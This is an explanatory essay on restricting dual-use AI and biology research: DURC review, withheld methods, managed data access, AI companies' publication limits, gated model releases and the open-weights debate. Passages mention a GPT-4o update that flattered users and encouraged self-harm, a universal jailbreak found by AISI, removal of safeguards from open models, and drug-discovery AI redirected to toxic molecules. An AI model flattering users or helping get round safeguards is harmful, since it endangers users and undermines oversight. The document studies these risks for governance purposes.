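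In the United States, university committees review "dual use research of concern". The University of Illinois Chicago's guide, *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, defines this as life sciences research that someone could foreseeably and directly misapply to pose a significant threat, for example to public health, crops or national security. That is a far higher threshold than the "some chance of adverse impacts" in the 2019 survey, and most research falls below it. The review also starts earlier than ethics review at a machine learning conference. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's guide of the same title tells researchers to assess a project when they propose it and throughout its life.

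The projects that must go to UMBC's committee involve physical materials such as infectious agents and toxins, so a researcher who only runs software might never deal with the committee. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses extending early risk–benefit reviews to AI models trained on biological data.

### A warning without the method

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on the security risks of new science. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse AI in its field. The company's researchers had never considered the question. They knew of concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers.

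In March 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence an experiment done to prepare a talk. Their software normally avoids molecules that it predicts to be toxic. When set to look for toxic ones instead, it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. They did not make or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction.

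Urbina and his co-authors published the result but withheld details of the method, which they had made available during peer review. Ekins describes the outside checks on the paper in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut further details. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

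The Spiez Laboratory was not a fully independent judge of the paper. It had prompted the experiment, and one of the authors worked there, according to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*. The editor and reviewers, who had less of a stake in the paper, wanted more taken out.

It is unclear how much protection the cuts gave. According to the paper, similar open-source software is readily available, so the missing details would probably have slowed a specialist only a little. The cuts also did not prevent what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, because anyone who read the news could learn that the idea worked. Ekins lists coverage by the BBC, The Economist and the Washington Post, among others.

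The authors wanted some of that attention. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from Lentzos's university, King's College London, presents the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. Ekins records contact with the White House in the month the paper came out, later invitations from arms control bodies, and a phone call from the FBI.

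Other researchers disagreed about how serious the danger was. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, approvingly describes the paper as a warning rather than a recipe. According to the review, the hazard is that a system built to find medicines is so easy to redirect, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them. If he is right, the paper needed less censorship but was also less useful as a warning.

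Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to engage with dual use, but asks in his slides whether it should have been published at all. He recommends that researchers weigh benefits and risks before they begin and ask whether they should do the work. He and his co-authors have also proposed waiting lists for risky software and statements in papers about the work's potential for misuse. But he worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

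### What protein designers promised

Researchers now use AI to design new proteins for medicines and materials. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on the safety of this work. The meeting led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, a statement that scientists in the field published in March 2024.

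More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed the commitment, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reports 154 signatures a week after publication. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports over 170 signatories in 2024, all leaders of research teams. They can decide what their laboratories release, which many respondents to the 2019 survey could not do.

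The signatories promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse". They also agreed to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Decoder reports that they generally support open access to AI systems but accept a need for limits on those that pose unresolved risks. The signatories declared that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweigh the harms, so a scientist could sign the statement without withholding anything.

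The commitments are voluntary, so a laboratory that releases a dangerous model would break its promise without violating any rule. Each signatory decides for itself what counts as overall harm or an unresolved risk. The promise about buying DNA is the easiest to check because every purchase has an invoice. The signatories also agreed to review the commitments regularly.

The statement emphasizes DNA because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and designers usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Screening these orders lets researchers keep sharing their software. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the statement while opposing limits on research. He said that governments should control the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself", as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules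 for AI protein design* (2024).

Other proposals from the field also focused on manufacturing. Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, reports that David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design, and the geneticist George Church had suggested keeping records of the DNA sequences for artificial proteins. In January 2025, experts met to build on the commitments, and their recommendations in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* include improving how DNA screening handles AI designs.

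GeekWire reported that the early signatories did not include researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The company pointed to its own AI principles and said it had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. The absence of its researchers is weak evidence of opposition, because a company may prefer to make its own commitments.

### Managed access to a paper

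In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found a gap in the screening that the signatories relied on. Freely available AI tools could rewrite proteins of concern so that the screening software at DNA companies no longer recognised them. With ten co-authors from other organizations, they described the problem and a partial remedy in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025. They worked only on computers, so they don't know how many of the rewritten proteins would be harmful.

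The team told the people who could fix the problem before anyone else. Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested improved fixes on a wider range of proteins. Around July 2024, it informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. It posted a preprint in December 2024, ten months before the paper came out.

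In the early months, the team also had to decide whom to trust. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it reasoned that it could safely include anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, a co-author, compared excluding such people to putting up a door behind someone who had already come in. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about attackers who could reach a discovery on their own.

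Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. The authors consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work and build defences, while others thought the details too dangerous to share. The authors left some details out of the paper they submitted and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

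The authors therefore proposed a form of managed access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organization. Science accepted the plan. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an article by Horvitz, says that this was, to the authors' knowledge, the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information. Together, the article and the podcast describe these terms:

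| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| What is public? | The paper, with much more information than the preprint |
| What is in the first restricted tier? | The rewritten protein sequences |
| What is in the second? | The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught |
| What is in the third? | The code |
| What must applicants provide? | Their identity, affiliation and intended use |
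| Who decides? | A committee of biosecurity experts, through IBBIS |
| What do successful applicants sign? | An agreement that includes non-disclosure terms |
| What happens after a refusal? | Applicants get the reasons and can respond |
| Who pays? | Microsoft, through an endowment to IBBIS |
| Can the terms change? | Yes: material can become public when the risk falls, and another organization can take over from IBBIS |

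The authors sorted the material by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm and already had the public tools. This test justified publishing more than they might have under a general rule of caution. Tessa Alexanian, an author who works at IBBIS, said in the podcast that "a lot of information got added back in" after the preprint. She had also heard from signatories of the protein-design commitments that the data made this paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity.

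IBBIS intends to approve most applications. Applicants from a recognised institution with a reason to want the data should have little trouble, and those without an affiliation can explain why they have none. This is much broader access than OpenAI gave through its GPT-2 partnerships, which covered four institutions the company had chosen. But a non-disclosure agreement can't undo a leak, so the main protection is the committee's choice of whom to approve.

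The people running the scheme are not entirely independent of the paper. IBBIS employs Alexanian, who helped write the study, and handles requests to check it, including requests from researchers who may want to show that it is wrong. IBBIS must give reasons for a refusal, which makes it harder to turn away a critic unfairly. Microsoft's funding is a smaller concern, because an endowment gives a donor less influence than an annual grant would.

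The comparison with computer security works better here than it did for GPT-2, because DNA companies could update their screening software. They had the fix long before the paper was public, so the delay harmed them little. It may have harmed other researchers more, since Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish. He hopes that having an example to follow will make this quicker for others.

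The fix is also incomplete and will become outdated. James Diggans, an author who works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and would like the exercise repeated every six months. Recognising dangerous proteins that nobody has designed yet is a significant challenge for the future, according to an outside reaction collected by the Science Media Centre.

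### Leaving data out of models

Some developers of biological AI have published their models but trained them without certain data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models performed worse on tests about viruses as a result.

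Leaving data out of a model's training doesn't take away access to anything that already exists, so it is a milder step than restricting publication. It is also reversible. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and the model got better at the tasks it had done badly. A developer who releases a model's weights can't stop users from doing this, so the protection depends on whether users can get the data.

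Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before AI developers can get it. They propose five levels:

| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else: the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
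| 3 | Data on the behaviour of viruses likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Data on changes that could make a pandemic virus more dangerous |

The controls would become stricter at each level and apply only to newly created data, so databases that are already public would stay open. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use patient records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the controls could even help open-source AI, because releasing a model is less worrying if its users can't get the data to make it dangerous.

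Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal rests on an untested assumption that a model needs data on what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to become dangerous. But some existing models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, the strictest controls could apply to the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments to find out which data matter, and it would be sensible to run these before making any law that is hard to change.

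A related article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, calls on governments, research funders and other organizations to restrict a narrow set of data. More than 100 researchers, including four of the article's authors, had already endorsed an appeal for data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The appeal shows support for data controls in general, but the other researchers did not endorse the five levels by backing it.

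The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has proposed similar limits on the models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access to the risk of each tool, so that only users who had passed a check could use the risky ones. NTI drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, according to *AIxBio*, its summary of the framework. NTI also wants funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures, which would give university laboratories a reason to take part.

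Some supporters also see managed access as a way to share more data. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) says in a memo that American biological data is scattered across systems that don't work together. It wants the federal government to build a managed-access system that would make data easier to use and more secure. A researcher could support that plan mainly because it would provide better data.

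*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who likes both proposals, raises the clearest objection, that the five levels might have restricted research early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any virus causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. That only partly answers the objection, because somebody would have to declare the outbreak significant, and data can be most useful in the weeks before its significance is obvious.

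Supporters have not settled how broad the controls should be. Jaime Yassif of NTI writes that it is still an open question whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader range of biological data. Broader controls would be harder to evade but would affect many more scientists whose work has nothing to do with pandemics.

### Why these researchers accept restrictions

The severity of the possible harm helps explain why researchers in this field discuss restrictions, but it explains less well which ones they accept. Most people can see why a new pandemic or a chemical attack would be terrible, while the harm from a convincing fake article is more diffuse. Researchers still disagree about particular papers. The experts who advised Microsoft's team were divided, von Csefalvay thought the fear of AI-designed weapons unreasonable, and Alexanian said that biology has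 even less consensus than computer security on how to handle dangerous information.

Existing institutions made restrictions more practical. Urbina and his co-authors could ask the Spiez Laboratory, a government laboratory, to read their paper, and Microsoft's team could warn many DNA companies through one consortium. OpenAI, by contrast, had trouble finding out whom to contact about copies of GPT-2. However, none of these institutions had a procedure ready for an AI paper. The Spiez Laboratory was involved because it had invited Urbina's company to speak, and Microsoft's team had to design its own system for its paper in Science.

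The explanation that best fits the evidence is that only a small part of the work is restricted. Urbina's team published its finding without the full method, Microsoft's team published its results and offers the rest to approved researchers, and Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most data unrestricted. In each case, scientists can still publish and get credit. The protein designers shifted much of the burden to DNA companies, which have to screen orders.

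These views come from people who chose to sign a statement or write a proposal, and other biologists may be less willing to accept restrictions. Even this group shows little support for keeping whole papers secret. Ekins comes closest to supporting it, but he raised the question only after his own paper was published.

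## AI companies' limits on papers and models

The largest AI companies sell products built on the methods that their researchers would like to publish, so the companies have a commercial reason for secrecy that most academic biologists don't have. Since about 2023, several of these companies have made it harder for their staff to publish papers. More recently, they have limited who can use their most capable models, usually citing the risk of cyberattacks. There is much stronger evidence that safety motivated the limits on models than the limits on papers.

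### Papers at Google DeepMind

By the end of 2020, Google was giving some papers a special review for "sensitive topics". ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* describes a staff meeting held after the company ousted two prominent women and rejected their work. Executives, who said they were trying to regain trust, promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. They said most papers would need no extra vetting. The questionnaire resembles the review that most respondents supported in 2019, so researchers may accept review in principle but still distrust the employer who runs it.

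The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

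DeepMind blocked other papers completely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, or compared it unfavourably with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says DeepMind also blocked research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In some of these cases, DeepMind reportedly worried about appearing "hostile".

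One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and some left directly because of the rules. Researchers need publications to get their next job, so this complaint is partly about self-interest. Another former scientist objected that DeepMind had come to care more about products than research for the public good. Seven people are too few to show how common these views were at DeepMind, and unhappy staff had more reason to talk to a journalist.

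DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. In ITdaily's account of the reply, DeepMind does not claim that the new rules protect the public.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, had left DeepMind a month before the report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. On this view, restricting publication can itself be a hazard, because no single organization can solve the problems alone. Carlini chose not to describe his disputes in detail, so outsiders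 can't tell whether DeepMind's leaders feared attacks, embarrassment or something else.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI for science and has an interest in other people's open research, but her concern is reasonable, because a rule written to protect chatbots could easily slow the release of a tool for biologists.

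### Papers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research with negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees left because of this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs.

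OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to WIRED, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The company could still be reluctant to publish bad news after expanding the scope, so the reply doesn't settle the main accusation. But the accusation came from four unnamed sources and a departing employee, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the unpublished findings.

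Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024, partly because he found the limits on publishing too strict. He said OpenAI's output was reviewed from so many angles that he struggled to publish on everything he considered important. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI disbanded his team, which had worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and moved the team's economists under Chatterji.

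In 2025, Meta added an extra review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory. The Information reported that some researchers saw this as a new limit on their freedom to share work, and that LeCun talked to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. Meta wanted the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, because an extra review can delay papers and discourage authors without blocking publication.

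Anthropic seems to decide what to publish by subject. Carlini, who joined the company after leaving DeepMind, writes that it doesn't publish its work on training better models and designing products, but does publish safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He wrote this before he started the job, after talking to its staff for more than twenty hours, and admitted that he had received special treatment and might not have been typical.

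Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Evaluators may need confidential details to test a model properly, and a company can fairly ask them to keep those details private. But if the company can also veto the findings, readers won't know whether an evaluator's silence means that the model was safe.

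Young AI companies publish little research of any kind. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main results:

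| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had never led a paper or preprint | More than half |
| Papers and preprints from all 317 companies | 2,077, of which 1,389 had passed peer review |
| Share of all AI papers published in 2025 | About 0.1% |
| Share of citations earned by the top 5% of companies | More than 90% |
| OpenAI researchers with at least five such papers | 8, out of about 4,500 employees |

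The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. It also doesn't cover Google or Meta, which are public companies. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, attributed the low numbers to commercial incentives. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance, while a drug company can patent a discovery and still publish it. Google patented parts of the design behind today's language models after publishing it in 2017, but according to Mohamed Abdalla, another researcher, nobody pays Google to use it.

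### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A company that cites safety may also be protecting a product, so the details of a restriction are better evidence of its purpose than the company's statement:

| Question | Suggests a safety reason | Suggests a commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company withhold? | The parts that would most help someone do harm | Whatever would help a rival or embarrass the company |
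| For how long? | Until defenders have a fix or the risk falls | For a set period, or until a product is on sale |
| Who can see it or appeal? | Outsiders with a good reason; those refused are told why | Nobody outside; the managers' decision is final |

DeepMind's reported rules look commercial by these tests. An unfavourable comparison between Gemini and a competitor would not help a criminal, and the six-month embargo applies whether or not anyone is building a defence. The papers on flaws in other companies' systems are harder to judge, because delaying them could have given those companies time to fix the flaws, but DeepMind's reported worry was about seeming hostile. The protein study led by Microsoft researchers did much better. The researchers restricted only the sequences and code, and applicants who are refused access can respond.

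A restriction may still improve safety if it lasts for a set period or has a commercial motive. Security researchers sometimes give a software company a fixed deadline so that it can't postpone a repair forever. And someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome secrecy about training methods, even if the company's motive is commercial. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that secrecy reliably helps. In 许's report, she says that both openly published and secret research could speed up the development of models that raise serious social and safety problems.

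### Limits on who can use a model

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of trusted partners, who were given access for testing, according to Sherwood News. The company said the model had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it feared attackers would use the same ability. The case for restricting Mythos is stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2, which OpenAI feared people would use to write fake news, because the hazard is more specific and a delay gives defenders time to repair the software.

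OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 differently, releasing it to the public but training it to refuse dangerous cyber requests, except from users vetted under a programme called Trusted Access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found it the most capable model yet on individual cyber tasks, though Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out an attack. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

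This approach lets far more people use and study the model, but it depends on the refusals working. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on any request, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly check the final version. Anthropic's approach depends on keeping the model secure, and Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos as a sign that the company's security might not be good enough to protect a dangerous model.

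OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra but reserved the model's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Managed access had been unusual in 2019, but by autumn 2026 all three companies had used it for a leading model.

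Restricted access makes results hard to replicate. Researchers without access to Mythos can't repeat the search for vulnerabilities or measure how often the model raises a false alarm. They can still check part of Anthropic's claim, because software makers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. Claims about safeguards are harder for them to check, because the evidence is how the model responds to thousands of attempts to misuse it.

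Critics also object that a few companies gain too much power. A company that picks its own partners decides which banks, software makers and governments can find their own weaknesses first. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should decide whether a model is safe to release, and compared the present system to a company marking its own homework. The EFF made much the same argument about OpenAI in 2019, when less was at stake.

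That June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including some of the company's own staff. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a possible, narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, and claimed that the same technique could affect other companies' models.

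Later in June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time during a preview period. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this a licensing system in practice. He was frustrated that officials had no defined standard for a safe model, but thought it was good that they were acting.

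Government approval addresses the complaint that companies judge themselves, but it doesn't reduce the concentration of power. It can also shut out researchers for reasons unrelated to what they would do with a model. The order on Fable and Mythos excluded people by nationality, so it would have barred a British scientist who wanted to test the safeguards without screening out Americans who wanted to break them.

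### Mathematics from an unreleased model

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub but did not release the model that produced them, according to Marchetti (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 Math Manuscripts From Hidden Model*. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, since a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. But readers can't tell from the manuscripts alone how often the model failed, and other researchers can't run it to find out.

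Many academics complained about the amount of material. Some called it a "giant bomb", and Altman refused to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*. At a meeting in London later that month, mathematicians criticised AI companies for flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers while keeping the details of other results private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) gives an example of the confusion this can cause. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean version did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the error is probably not fatal, but readers of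 the paper are following a different proof from the one the computer checked.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results but published only two. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a needle needs to turn around, to any number of dimensions. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain hard problems. OpenAI withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and has said it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

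OpenAI's choice of which proof to withhold doesn't suggest a fear of misuse. It published the result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which seems closer to a possible hazard because encryption relies on problems that are hard for computers to solve. The withheld proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists already assume is sound because its predictions match their measurements. Checking a proof before publication is a normal scientific precaution, but mathematicians usually show a proof to others so that they can look for mistakes, and five people will take a long time to check 1,147 pages.

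The committee members also have a head start on any discoveries that follow from the proof. *Getting Access*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University, accuses them of keeping the proof secret for their own use. The post also passes on a rumour that a small group of American theorists is arranging preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The blog reports that some panels at a recent workshop were for academics only, because many participants feared that people connected to the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. If that is right, unequal access to models is making academics more secretive as well.

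In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that companies are hiding results too dangerous to publish. The feared result concerns P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. A fast, practical method for doing so would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. A paper describing it would be dangerous even without code or weights, because any competent programmer could use the method. But the existence of hidden results is only a rumour, and a proof that a fast method exists might not provide a usable one.

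### What experts recommended in 2023

The gradual release of models follows advice that experts gave before most of these cases. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that laboratories should put safety restrictions on how people use their models.

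Three of the statements directly concern publication: that laboratories should deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few users; that they should review research internally for possible harms before publishing it; and that they should not open-source a powerful model unless they can show that it is safe enough. The last is a clear restriction on publication, and the 2019 question on review included nothing like it.

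Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, and many of those invited worked on AI safety or governance. Their results show what a group of specialists wanted, but can't be used to estimate how many machine learning researchers agreed. In the much larger UCL survey a year later, most researchers thought advanced models should be open-source. The two results may conflict less than they seem, since a researcher could favour open models in general but make an exception for one that nobody had shown to be safe.

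### The dispute over open weights

The strongest arguments for releasing weights concern research and power. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights make research more widespread and control over AI less concentrated. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, for example, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the best available without anyone's approval. No company could have cut off their access because it disliked their results.

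The same features make harm difficult to stop. When testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it has released that model's weights, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Users can also train an open model further to remove its safeguards, and they have shared thousands of text models altered in this way. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

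Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks supporters of closed models exaggerate how much control those models offer. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, while criminals can use one of the two million open models already online. Many of the strongest of these models come from Chinese companies that US rules can hardly reach. In July 2026, Mozilla was among 35 companies that signed an open letter warning the US government not to restrict open models too much.

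The argument about revocation holds for abilities that open models already have, but not for a model that can do something no open model can. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it had such an ability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was 3 to 6 months behind. If those estimates hold for cyber abilities, restricting a leading model gives defenders between a few months and a year, which is enough time to repair a lot of software.

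Both sides have money at stake. Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, so closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. He suggests that this gives makers of closed models a reason to stress the dangers of openness. The companies that signed the letter also have interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted it, sells chips to people who run open models as well as to those who build closed ones. Krikorian also says that 79% of developers build with open models, but that figure reflects how useful and cheap the models are, not what developers think about releasing a dangerous one.

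Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of openness between the two positions. Developers would assess each model's risks and release its weights only if they had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. Weaker models could stay fully open. This distinction matters because some of the most downloaded open models are about 400 times larger than others, and their capabilities are likely to differ greatly. Özcan and colleagues present the plan as a way to protect openness, though they concede that few studies have measured the economic benefits of open-weight models.

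Deciding what counts as credible evidence is hard. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so testing the model as released would not be sufficient. Casper and colleagues want developers to test what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its protections. They also suggest giving people partial access before releasing the weights, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2, but it did so by releasing smaller versions, whose weights it could not take back.

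Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as some have done with biological models. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a language model's knowledge of biological threats, and in one study the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering does less to prevent abusive language, which a model can easily relearn. Nobody yet knows whether it would work for cyberattacks, where breaking into a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

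How well any system of tiers works also depends on how many developers adopt it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice asks developers to take precautions before release, but it is voluntary. A careful company could therefore follow every step and still protect the public only for the months it takes a less careful company to catch up.
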